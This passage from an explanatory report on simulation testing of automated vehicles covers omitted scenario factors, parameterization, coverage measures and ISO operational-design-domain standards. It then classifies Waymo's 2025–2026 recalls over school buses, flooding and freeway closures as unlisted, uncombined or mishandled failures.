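| Braking leader | 4,820 | 2,202 | 1,303 | 6 | 15 |

A run failed the first of three criteria if a collision occurred, the second if the time to collision dropped below one second, and the third if the "brake threat number" reached 0.8. This number measures how hard it is to avoid a collision by braking. Above 1, braking cannot prevent the collision.

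A simplified version of a manoeuvre gives a false negative if it passes when the recorded version fails, and a false positive if it fails when the recorded version passes. Recall is the share of recorded failures that also occur in the simplified runs, and precision is the share of simplified failures that also occur with the recorded motion. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 1 only if both are 1. The researchers compared seven simplified versions of the cut-in, seven of the cut-out and five of the braking leader.

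The failures that disappeared when the braking leader followed a linear or sinusoidal profile were false negatives. They probably arose because drivers don't brake evenly. Suppose a car slows from 30 to 20 m/s in five seconds. At a constant 2 m/s², it covers 125 m. If the driver brakes at 4 m/s² for two seconds and then eases off, reaching 20 m/s in the same total time, the average deceleration is the same but the car covers only 115 m. Replacing the real profile with the average therefore gives the ego vehicle 10 m of room it would not have on the road, which turns a narrow collision into a pass.

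A different kind of parameterization lost far fewer failures. It used singular value decomposition, which finds a few characteristic curves that can be combined to approximate the recorded speed profiles. The only parameters needed for each manoeuvre are then the weights of those curves. Five parameters gave the best results in the braking cases for every model and criterion, and four or five were generally best for cut-ins. But the weights have no direct physical meaning, so an engineer can't easily say what range they should have or ask an expert whether a value is plausible.

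A simplification that is cautious in one situation can hide failures in another. Treating the lane change as instantaneous tended to be cautious in cut-ins, but in cut-outs, combining it with constant speeds removed so many failures that the F1 score fell almost to zero for RSS and FSM. This is possibly because the ego vehicle can react sooner to the slower car ahead when the car between them leaves the lane instantly.

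Some of the scores carry little information. With Reg157, all but one of the 4,820 braking cases failed the time-to-collision criterion, so even a crude simplification could get a perfect F1 score, as all five did. RSS had only six collisions with a braking leader, so missing one lowers recall by 17 percentage points. The general pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

The baseline has weaknesses too. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) notes that replayed traffic can't react, so the interaction stops being realistic as soon as the tested vehicle departs from the recording. This experiment departs from the recording by design. At a headway of 0.2 seconds and 100 km/h, the other car moves over less than 6 m in front of the ego vehicle, which the other car's real driver might never have done. Because the headways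 are evenly spaced, the failure counts aren't accident rates. The four driver models are also benchmarks, not automated driving systems.

The more important limit for omitted factors is that the comparison detects only what the parameterization removed from the recording. Neither version of a manoeuvre has a variable for rain or ice, so even a perfect F1 score would apply to only one setting of those conditions. De Gelder and Op den Camp note that a simulator that models precipitation would probably need it as a parameter.

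### When the other car reacts

De Gelder and Op den Camp varied how the other car moves, but not whether it responds to the ego vehicle. Glasmacher, Sonntag and Eckstein (2025) examined this in *Comparison of Parametrization Approaches for Scenario-Based Testing*, using 435,456 simulations of one situation, a car approaching from the right at an intersection. In the first version, the other car keeps a constant speed. In the second, it speeds up or slows down to provoke a collision until it reaches a fixed point, then holds its speed. In the third, it keeps trying to provoke a collision until the paths cross.

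They ran all three against eight systems: one that doesn't react, one with automatic emergency braking, one with a gentler intersection assistant, and one with both, each at two approach speeds. The car that aimed for a collision up to the fixed point caused more crashes than the constant-speed car when the system had no emergency braking, but fewer when it did. By steering towards a central conflict, it turned marginal cases into ones that the brakes could handle more easily.

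Glasmacher and colleagues conclude that the effect of a parameterization is hard to predict. They advise against comparing results from different scenario designs without detailed knowledge of each. The study did not compare the three versions with recorded traffic, so it shows that their results differ but not which version is closest to real driving. It also covers only one situation, although the researchers expect similar effects in others.

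### When can a result carry over to other conditions?

A team can sometimes draw conclusions beyond z₀, but it needs an argument that the tests themselves don't supply.

Suppose more grip never makes an outcome worse, so the miss distance m(x, z) never decreases as friction z increases. If the team sets z₀ to the lowest friction in the operational design domain and m(x, z₀) is positive for every x, then m(x, z) is positive at every higher friction. A clean search at z₀ would therefore cover the whole friction range, provided that it was thorough. Under the same assumption, any collision on a dry road would also happen on ice, but a pass on a dry road doesn't rule out a collision on ice.

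The assumption is plausible for the physics of braking but much less so for a whole driving system. A learned controller may brake early on a surface it classifies as slippery and late on one that is only damp. Glasmacher and colleagues' aggressive car shows why the team shouldn't rely on intuition to pick the worst setting. If several factors are omitted, the team also needs to find the worst combination of settings, and the other car's behaviour may be most dangerous on a road that isn't the most slippery.

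Worst-case defaults also have a practical drawback. In the earlier calculation, a car that only brakes could not avoid a collision at 100 km/h for any gap below 33 m on a road that limits deceleration to 2.5 m/s². Tests over more than half of the range of gaps then fail whatever the controller does. Those failures are real, but they are no help in evaluating the software, and they can make it harder to find the cases where better software would have helped.

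One slice is also enough if the team can prove that z has no effect, so that f(x, z) = f(x, z₀) for all z. For example, an emergency brake that uses only radar receives the same signal by day and by night. Darkness may change how often a given x occurs, such as a close cut-in, but it doesn't change the outcome at that x.

Proof that an omitted factor doesn't matter has to concern the vehicle, not the simulator. In Sorokin and colleagues' simple simulator, glare can't matter because the driving software receives exact positions. A thousand runs with different sun angles would give identical results, and a team could easily mistake this for robustness to glare.

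### What does each new dimension cost?

Where no such argument is available, the team has to make z a parameter. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the number of tests a grid needs. The volume of the scenario space is the product of the widths of all the continuous ranges and the number of options for each discrete parameter. The number of tests is this volume divided by the volume that one test represents, rounded up. The volume that one test represents depends on the resolution the testers consider fine enough.

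In the cut-in example, a grid with steps of 5 km/h in ego speed, 5 m in gap and 0.17 m/s in lateral speed has 12 × 11 × 10, or 1,320, tests. The detailed cut-in runs in *SimFusion* took about 28 seconds each, so this grid would take around ten hours. Testing several values of each factor that nobody discussed would multiply both the number of tests and the running time.

| Added factor | Values | Total tests | Time at 28 s per test |
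|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,320 | 10 hours |
| Road friction | 5 | 6,600 | 2 days |
| Dirt on the sensors | 4 | 26,400 | 9 days |
| Type of the other vehicle | 3 | 79,200 | 26 days |

Several computers can share the work, but factors that change during a run add far more of it than factors that stay fixed. If the other car can brake at any of five levels in each of ten seconds, that one factor has 5¹⁰ settings, nearly ten million. Zhang and colleagues point out that values at different time steps aren't independent, so many of these sequences are physically impossible, but the search space still grows significantly.

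Engineers can avoid testing the full grid by covering combinations of only a few factors at a time. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* (Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) uses 193 features to model scenarios for an adaptive cruise control. These include 31 parameters, most of them divided into ranges such as low, medium and high speed. If each parameter had three ranges, the full grid would have about 600 trillion cells. Seven scenarios were enough to include every feature once, and 80 included every pair. But a failure that needs three conditions together, such as high speed, a short gap and a wet road, may not appear in any of the 80, even though each pair of those conditions does.

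Random sampling doesn't have this problem. Ten thousand clean random tests support the same 0.03% bound with three parameters or with thirty, because the calculation uses only the number of tests and failures. But the team now needs to know the joint distribution of all thirty, including how rain relates to speed and speed to the gap. If only 2% of real cut-ins happen on roads that aren't dry, only about 200 of the 10,000 tests will cover those conditions.

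Teams with a limited budget can use sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the danger of a scenario. *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) combined it with three search methods in a motorway case study, and the results suggest that the analysis can help some of these methods find critical scenarios. It can also justify dropping a parameter that makes little difference, but it can't rank a factor that never varied, and a parameter that has little effect on a dry road may have a large one on a wet road.

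### Coverage of which space?

Test reports often summarise a campaign as a coverage ratio, which Zhao and colleagues define as the verified volume divided by the total volume of the scenario space. If all 1,320 tests in the example pass, they cover 100% of the three-parameter box. If the definition of the space also includes five levels of friction, the same tests cover 20%, and adding the sensor and vehicle rows reduces that to 1.7%. Coverage falls even though the car and the test results stay the same. Zhao and colleagues intend the total to represent the entire operational design domain, but someone still has to list the ranges and options that go into the formula.

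Statistical claims have the same limit. After a vehicle passes all the sampled tests, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* aims to certify that it avoids collisions in a stated proportion of situations, each defined by a setting of the chosen parameters. A certificate for 99% of these situations does not show how the vehicle would behave in them on an untested road surface.

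Measures of diversity can have the same limitation. In *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes*, Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) score a set of scenarios by how far apart the vehicles' trajectories are, using positions, speeds and accelerations. They state that the score doesn't consider the road network or environmental conditions. They also want a good score not to rise when a duplicate is added, which makes sense when road and weather are the same throughout, as they assume. But if a team pools scenarios from different weather conditions, a dry cut-in and the identical cut-in in heavy rain have a distance of zero. The rainy version then counts as redundant, and a tool that selects tests by this score could drop it.

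## Can the factors be listed in advance?

To add omitted factors to its search, a team first has to know what they are. Engineers have compiled general lists of what a traffic scene can contain, and some of these lists are now international standards. A team can use them to catch factors it forgot, such as a slippery road or a low sun, but they help much less with factors that nobody has written down. Most of the lists also describe things one at a time, without the relations between them.

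### Six layers for a traffic scene

The best-known scheme sorts everything in a scene into layers. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) trace its history in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*. Schuldt's 2017 dissertation used four layers: the road network, adaptations of it to a particular situation, road users, and environmental conditions. In 2018 Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer expanded the scheme to five by separating the road from its signs and markings and giving temporary changes, such as roadworks, their own layer. Bock and colleagues added a sixth layer for digital information the same year. Much of this work supported PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway driving.

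By then, different publications were putting the same object in different layers, so Scholtes and colleagues redefined all six layers and extended them to city traffic. They put the road and its signs and markings back in one layer, and used the second layer for roadside structures, which are few on motorways but common in towns.

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, surface material, potholes, markings, signs, traffic lights |
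| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails, street lamps, tunnels |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, covered markings, sand on the road |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Moving and parked vehicles, pedestrians, animals, a ball |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Rain, fog, wind, position of the sun, wet or icy road |
| 6. Digital information | State of a traffic light, messages between vehicles, network coverage |

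An object can belong to different layers at different times. A tree beside the road belongs to layer 2. While it is falling, it has a trajectory and belongs to layer 4, and once it lies across the lane, it belongs to layer 3. A traffic light belongs to layer 1, but its colour belongs to layer 6. Two teams can compare their scenarios layer by layer only if they assign the same things to the same layers.

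Almost any physical object has a place in this scheme, but the scheme doesn't list them all, and Scholtes and colleagues describe their own table of examples as incomplete. In the cut-in example, a sheet of ice that slides off the other car's roof would go into layer 4, but nothing in the definition of that layer would lead an engineer to think of ice.

The model also deliberately leaves out anything that is not physically observable and the same for every road user. This excludes goals and intentions, as well as occlusion, because what is hidden depends on who is looking. An engineer can, however, calculate occlusion from the positions of the objects. The model omits the friction coefficient because it depends on the tyre as well as the road, yet friction turned a pass into a collision at 100 km/h and a 30 m gap. A team that worked through the layers would find "wet" and "icy" in layer 5,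 but would still have to choose a tyre to set the friction coefficient.

An ontology goes further than a list by defining classes of things and the relations between them in formal logic, so that software can draw conclusions. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) built one for urban traffic, based on the six layers, in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*. They give the example of a kindergarten near the road, where children are likely to be around at pick-up time and may behave unpredictably, so a driver may have to brake hard. Software can recognise this risk from the building, the children and the time of day before any car brakes, but only if someone has already identified the pattern and written the rule.

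Westhofen and colleagues think engineers can model a restricted domain such as a motorway fairly quickly. They consider cities harder because they are open contexts, in which new kinds of objects and behaviour can appear without warning. A list of urban factors can therefore go out of date even if it was complete when it was written.

### Standards for describing where a system works

Taxonomies of the operational design domain serve the more practical purpose of giving manufacturers standard terms for the conditions their systems can handle. The British standards body published the first, PAS 1883 (BSI, 2020). It informed the international standard ISO 34503, *Specification for operational design domain* (2023), which divides conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. PAS 1883 is now a guide to that standard (BSI, *Operational design domain*, 2025), and its scope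 includes extra attributes for vehicle types and vulnerable road users (BSI, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*).

ISO 34504, *Scenario categorization* (2024), classifies scenarios instead of domains. It provides tags, and a category contains all scenarios that share a given set of tags. For the cut-in, the tags for the other vehicle could be "passenger car", "changing lane", "in the adjacent lane" and "slower". If a category has no tag for a topic, its scenarios can vary in that respect. A cut-in category with no weather tag includes cut-ins in snow, so a report that a system passed its tests in this category could mislead readers if every test took place in dry weather.

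ASAM (2025), which develops technical standards for the car industry, released OpenODD, a data model and set of file formats for these descriptions. OpenODD doesn't prescribe a list of factors. Andreas Richter of Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles calls it "taxonomy-agnostic" (Iggulden, 2026, *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM's Technical Seminar 2026*), and Volkswagen has its own internal taxonomy. Two companies can therefore both use OpenODD correctly while describing the world with different factors.

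| Document | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PAS 1883 | Guidance on ISO 34503 and additional attributes | BSI released the current version in March 2025 |
| ISO 34503 | Taxonomy and rules for defining a domain | First edition, August 2023 |
| ISO 34504 | Tags for grouping scenarios | Current since February 2024 |
| OpenODD | Data model and exchange formats | ASAM released version 1.0.0 in April 2025 |

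### From a taxonomy entry to a test parameter

ISO 34503 requires an objective measurement for every attribute. In its example of a system designed only for light rain, light rain is defined as less than 2.5 mm/h. In a logical scenario, this attribute becomes a rainfall parameter ranging from 0 to 2.5 mm/h. The standard also calls for tests across the boundary of the domain and outside it, where the system should, for example, refuse to engage. The range therefore has to extend further, perhaps to 10 mm/h.

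An entry can also link two parameters. In another of the standard's examples, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain, so the speed limit depends on the rainfall. A manufacturer can also set a time limit, such as two minutes of heavy rain, which makes the duration of the rain a parameter.

The simulator still has to convert millimetres per hour into drops on a lens, weaker laser reflections and water on the road, and the taxonomy entry doesn't specify how. At the same rainfall rate, a road can have a thin film of water or a deep puddle, depending on how well it drains and how long it has been raining. So two teams can run quite different tests and both report that they covered rain up to 2.5 mm/h.

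ISO 34503 makes gaps easier to notice by treating a general attribute as including all the predefined attributes below it, even those the manufacturer doesn't mention. A company that lists "rainfall" without a limit is therefore claiming that its system can operate in heavy rain. The standard also requires a comparison between the test scenarios and the domain definition, which would reveal if a system approved for rain had been tested only on dry simulated roads.

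### Nineteen more factors for the cut-in

The three parameters in the cut-in search all belong to layer 4. A modest selection from the six layers adds 19 more.

| Layer | Factors added to the cut-in | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curve radius, gradient, lane width, surface material | 4 |
| 2 | Guardrail or wall beside the lane, bridge or tunnel | 2 |
| 3 | Roadworks markings, sand or soil on the road | 2 |
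| 4 | Type of the other vehicle, its speed after the lane change, a car behind the ego vehicle, an object on the road | 4 |
| 5 | Precipitation, fog, wet or icy surface, position of the sun, wind | 5 |
| 6 | Variable speed-limit sign, message from the other car | 2 |

Another engineer would get a different number, for instance by splitting precipitation into rain, snow and hail. The exercise is still useful, because the layers cover three of the four features of the cut-in that nobody on the original team had discussed: the other car's later speed, its type and the road surface. They miss the fourth, dirt on the sensors, because they describe the surroundings and not the tested vehicle.

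If each of the 22 factors has three values, there are 3²², or about 31 billion, combinations. A detailed cut-in run in *SimFusion* takes 28 seconds, so one computer would need about 28,000 years to test them all at that speed.

### Testing every pair of values

Testers usually don't try to cover every combination of factors. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, write that most coverage arguments consider one factor at a time, or interactions of at most two or three. For four factors with three values each, nine tests are enough to include every pair of values from different factors, while covering every combination takes 81.

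| Test | Gap | Road | Light | Other vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Dry | Daylight | Car |
| 2 | Short | Wet | Low sun | Motorcycle |
| 3 | Short | Icy | Night | Truck |
| 4 | Medium | Dry | Low sun | Truck |
| 5 | Medium | Wet | Night | Car |
| 6 | Medium | Icy | Daylight | Motorcycle |
| 7 | Long | Dry | Night | Motorcycle |
| 8 | Long | Wet | Daylight | Truck |
| 9 | Long | Icy | Low sun | Car |

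If the system fails whenever a motorcycle cuts in at night, test 7 reveals it. But suppose the camera fails to detect a truck only when a low sun reflects off a wet road. The tests include a wet road with a truck, a low sun with a truck, and a wet road with a low sun, but never all three together. For any three of the factors, the nine tests cover only 9 of the 27 possible combinations.

The method scales well. The 22 factors form 231 pairs with nine combinations of values each, or 2,079 pairs of values in total. A random test contains any given pair of values with probability 1/9, so some test always covers at least a ninth of the pairs still missing. If the team picks such a test each time, at most 2,079 × (8/9)⁶⁵ ≈ 0.98 pairs remain after 65 tests, which means none. Running those tests takes about half an hour. By the same reasoning, 282 tests are enough to cover every combination of values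 of any three factors, and running them takes a little over two hours.

Testing every combination of a few listed factors is therefore feasible if a few values can represent each factor. But those values can miss failures that occur between them. A learned controller that fails only at a gap of 24 m, an ego speed of 97 km/h and a lateral speed of 1.7 m/s could pass a test labelled "medium gap, medium speed, fast lane change" that used slightly different values. Engineers also have to exclude impossible combinations, such as a dry road in heavy rain outside a tunnel, without excluding rare but possible ones.

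### Lists of behaviours and relations

In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) point out that a domain definition describes where a vehicle may drive but not what it must be able to do there. They try to supply the missing behaviours by deriving 21 from the six layers: eight for motorways, such as responding to a cut-in; eight for cities; and five for hubs, where vehicles queue and dock. Combining a behaviour with settings of the operational design domain produces a family of scenarios, such as a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap.

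A second list gives engineers another chance to notice an omission. An engineer going through road conditions may not think of an approaching ambulance, but "emergency vehicle response" is one of the 21 behaviours. However, a factor missing from the layers is also missing from every scenario family the method generates. The classification can also mislead. Shinde and colleagues label the cut-in response as mainly lateral control, while the calculation in the running example assumes the ego vehicle only brakes. They call the taxonomy illustrative and say it isn't complete.

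Mühlenstädt and Bause represent a scene as a graph. Each road user is a node, and a link between two nodes records whether one is leading, following, beside or travelling in the opposite direction to the other. In a cut-in, the link between two vehicles changes from beside to leading. A graph can include any number of vehicles, which is difficult with a fixed list of parameters. They compare recorded and simulated scenes with hand-made patterns and calculate what share of the nodes the patterns cover. They also train a neural network to place similar scenes close together, which could help to identify unusual ones.

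Someone still has to choose which relations to record. With the default settings, a car in the next lane counts as a neighbour only up to 50 m ahead, whereas a leading vehicle counts up to 100 m. In the running example, a cut-in can start at a gap of 55 m. The other car would then appear as a leading vehicle without first being a neighbour, and a search for a change from neighbour to leading vehicle would miss it. Mühlenstädt and Bause say that motorways may need longer distances. Users can also add attributes such as a vehicle's acceleration, but none of the four relations covers a person holding a sign.

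### A raincoat and a stop sign

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the self-driving safety specialist Koopman uses examples to explain why lists fall short. One depends on the relation between a person and a stop sign. If a person is resting a hand on the pole of a permanent stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding a pole with a stop sign on it, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

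The standards list nearly all the elements of a scene in which a road worker holds a sign and controls traffic with it. ISO 34503 distinguishes movable signs from fixed ones, and ISO 34504 has tags for road-works crews and people directing traffic. But a test set could include every one of these entries, and even every pair, without showing a worker using the sign this way. An ontology could express "holds" as a relation, but only after someone had recognised that it changes what the car should do.

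Other factors are missed because a list stops at some level of detail. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. ISO 34504 has tags for children, adults and wheelchair users, and for road users who make themselves noticeable with lights, sounds or gestures, but none of these tags covers clothing. The committee could add a tag for clothing colour, but it would not cover patterns. Koopman asks how a car would classify a student wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it.

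The raincoat also shows a weakness of varying one listed factor at a time. People wear raincoats and carry umbrellas when it rains, but a simulator's rain parameter changes only the rain unless someone has programmed the pedestrians' clothing to change with it. A team can therefore test heavy rain thoroughly without ever showing the system a yellow raincoat.

The condition of the vehicle is another gap. ISO 34503 includes the tested vehicle among the dynamic elements but covers its internal state only in an informative annex, which contains no requirements. Worn tyres, a heavy load or a dirty lens can affect the outcome of a cut-in. Scholtes and colleagues acknowledge that their model may need additions for machine perception, including reflections and contamination.

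A list of factors for one scene also can't easily describe an event that affects a whole fleet. Many robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, who help vehicles that are unsure what to do. Koopman warns that a power cut could make many vehicles ask for help at once. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of 1,000 cars needs two minutes of help every five hours. About seven assistants are then busy on average. If every car needs two minutes of help every ten minutes during a power cut, the company needs 200. A simulation of one car at a dark traffic light would miss this problem because that car would get help immediately. Real fleets have already had this kind of problem.

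Koopman concludes that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many such cases. Many of his examples consist of ordinary things in an unusual arrangement, so adding entries to a list of factors won't make it complete. Because his evidence is a collection of examples, it can't show how much risk the unlisted factors carry.

### Conformity and completeness

A shared list still has advantages. Birkemeyer and colleagues could show that optimisation-based generators concentrate on moving road users only because they had a set of layers to compare them with. ASAM intends a machine-readable domain definition to set the boundaries of testing and help testers cover them. Iggulden reports Richter's argument that manufacturers and authorities have to agree on the same terms. Without that agreement, a regulator would find it hard to tell whether two companies that used the same words had tested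 the same conditions.

A team that fills in every row may mistake the result for a complete description of the road. ISO 34503 warns that in practice a domain definition "will not be exhaustive enough" to cover everything in the place where the vehicle operates. Its remedy is a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves the domain. This safeguard is weakest for factors that the list omits, because the vehicle triggers the manoeuvre by comparing current conditions with the listed attributes. Heavy rain can take the vehicle outside its domain because the definition sets a limit for it, but a yellow raincoat can't if clothing isn't an attribute.

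Descriptions of these methods can encourage readers to treat a list of factors as complete. Mühlenstädt and Bause write that the PEGASUS method aims to ensure the completeness of relevant test runs, but Scholtes and colleagues give only incomplete examples for the layers at its core. A list can support the narrower claim that a team considered each entry. To find candidate factors that are not on the list, engineers need other methods, such as analyses based on guide words or on the system's control structure.

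The rules for changing the list could also be better. Under ISO 34503, a company has to justify adding an attribute, but it may ignore a listed attribute it considers irrelevant, and the same clause doesn't require a reason. Since an ignored attribute can easily become an omitted factor in the tests, exclusions need a written reason at least as much as additions do. De Gelder and Op den Camp propose that Regulation 157 require testers to justify their choice of parameters, and a similar requirement would make sense here too.

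## What did the failures of driverless fleets turn on?

Koopman's examples show how a list of factors can fall short, but not how often real failures involve something nobody listed. Driverless taxi fleets now provide some evidence on this, because their failures on public roads lead to citations, recalls and investigations.

A failure can come about in three ways. The developers may never have listed the feature that mattered, like the sheet of ice in the cut-in (an unlisted factor). They may have listed every feature involved but never tested the combination that caused the failure (an uncombined factor). Or they may have known about the case and mishandled it, through a poor design choice, a repair that didn't work or a mistake in operation (a mishandled factor). More tests with the existing parameters can reveal an uncombined factor but not an unlisted one. A mishandled factor is already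 known, so it needs better engineering.

An outsider can't classify a failure with certainty without knowing what the company tested beforehand, and companies rarely publish that. But if the car responded to a feature in a specific way, its developers had almost certainly listed that feature, and if the company had already reported the same failure, it knew about the case.

### Five recalls in a year

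Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, filed five recalls with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In these recalls, Waymo updates the software or restricts where and when the cars can drive, without bringing the cars back to a garage.

| Recall | Triggering condition | Vehicles | Remedy | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
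| December 2025 | Stopped school bus that the car appears to be blocking | 3,067 | Software update | Uncombined |
| May 2026 | Flooded lane on a higher-speed road | 3,791 | Interim: no driving where and when the flood risk is high | Uncombined or mishandled |
| June 2026 | Construction zone on a freeway | 3,871 | Software update, after a halt to freeway driving | Uncombined or mishandled |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lane | 4,488 | Interim: no freeway driving | Mishandled |
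| November 2026 | Police officer directing traffic, then hidden from view | 4,488 | Software update | Uncombined |

The vehicle numbers count every car with the affected software, whether or not the car failed. Cars in a fleet share software, so a weakness in one is usually present in thousands. Manufacturers write their own recall reports. Waymo left the cause field blank in the first three, so its explanations for those come from its descriptions of the defect.

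The school-bus failure arose from two pieces of software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an older feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. With the new method, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to Waymo, the older feature had never caused this behaviour before the August release.

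Waymo's list clearly included school buses and stopping for them. The tests probably lacked an encounter in which the new prediction method activated the older feature. A simulated bus with flashing lights and an extended arm doesn't expose the fault unless the car calculates that it is in the way. The "uncombined" label is fairly safe here, although half of the combination was a software change rather than a feature of the road.

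Test driving was unlikely to reveal the problem before release. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. If all 3,067 cars drove every day, they received one citation per 13,000 car-days, and 100 test cars would take about four months on average to receive one. The true rate of failures was higher, because police don't see every violation. The first known case, on 22 September, led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

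Flooding shows most clearly that naming a factor isn't the same as testing it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. So the software had a category for such water.

Slowing down is a sensible response to a shallow puddle, and a car that stopped for every puddle on a fast road would endanger the traffic behind it. Slowing down is wrong only when the water is deep. A test plan can include flooded roads, 40 mph roads, and the two together, and still miss this failure if it never varies the water depth from the simulator's default.

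This recall is harder to classify. Waymo may not have tested deep water at higher speeds, or it may have tested it and decided that slowing down was enough, which would make it a mishandled case. The recall covers software from as early as March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before the single event in the report.

The hand-signal recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but its view of the officer was then temporarily blocked. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall. Engineers are familiar with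 both hand signals and obstructed views, but this failure depended on their order, because the car had to keep obeying an instruction after losing sight of the person who gave it. A test in which the officer stays visible can't check that. It is plausible to classify the failure as uncombined, but Waymo's short public explanation doesn't rule out a known weakness.

### Failures that came back

Waymo finished installing its school-bus update on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that, according to a lawyer for the school district in Austin, Texas, five of the district's 19 documented violations came after Waymo gave assurances about its updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of those five cars may not have had the new software yet, but this doesn't explain the later violations. *Waymo Driverless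 Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, even though Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses in December.

One of the January cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather on a dry road. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

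This is a mishandled case, and that classification is about as certain as one made from outside the company can be. The company knew the situation and had just repaired its software for it, and the car initially did the right thing. A simulation of the car alone would have recorded a pass. To expose the failure, the simulation would have needed to include the assistant's answer as a parameter, with wrong answers among its values.

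In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had completed the update. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That suggests an improvement, but a violation doesn't always lead to a citation.

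Failures at freeway closures followed a similar pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its cars' recognition of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to Waymo, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

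The two explanations point to different types of failure. If the car recognised the cones but drove between them to avoid something else, the problem was a conflict between two hazards that the software could handle separately but that the scenarios had not combined. If it didn't recognise the zone at all, it mishandled a very ordinary factor. Scholtes and colleagues had already included roadworks signs and covered markings as examples in their third layer in 2020.

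Waymo halted freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers reports that its cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's motor vehicle department restricted the company's freeway driving on 11 November. The department called the operations an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country too. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

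By November, closed lanes were a known unsafe case in the sense of ISO 21448, and the failures behind that recall therefore count as mishandled. Waymo had already recalled almost 4,000 cars over construction zones and still hadn't covered enough of the ways a lane can be closed. The company attributes the events to unusual circumstances, and the exact arrangement of cones, signs and traffic may well have been new each time.

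The interim remedy for flooding and closed lanes was to narrow the conditions in which the cars could operate. This can prevent harm before anyone understands the failure, but only if the company can tell in advance where the hazard will occur. Weather forecasts and maps can keep cars away from many floods, but they are less help in predicting where an officer will step into an intersection.

### Was anything missing from the list?

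None of the five recalls clearly involved an unlisted factor. An incident shortly before the California ban is a better candidate. A Waymo car tried to overtake a police "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, but the police blocked it.

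Any list of scenario factors would include police cars and flashing lights. But a scenario in which another vehicle changes lanes once, at constant speed, can't represent a traffic break, in which a police car sweeps back and forth to close the whole road. Other drivers also have to infer what that movement means. If Waymo's scenarios had no such pattern, the factor was unlisted in its tests. But traffic breaks are common in California, so the company may have known about them, and classifying the factor as unlisted is little more than a guess.

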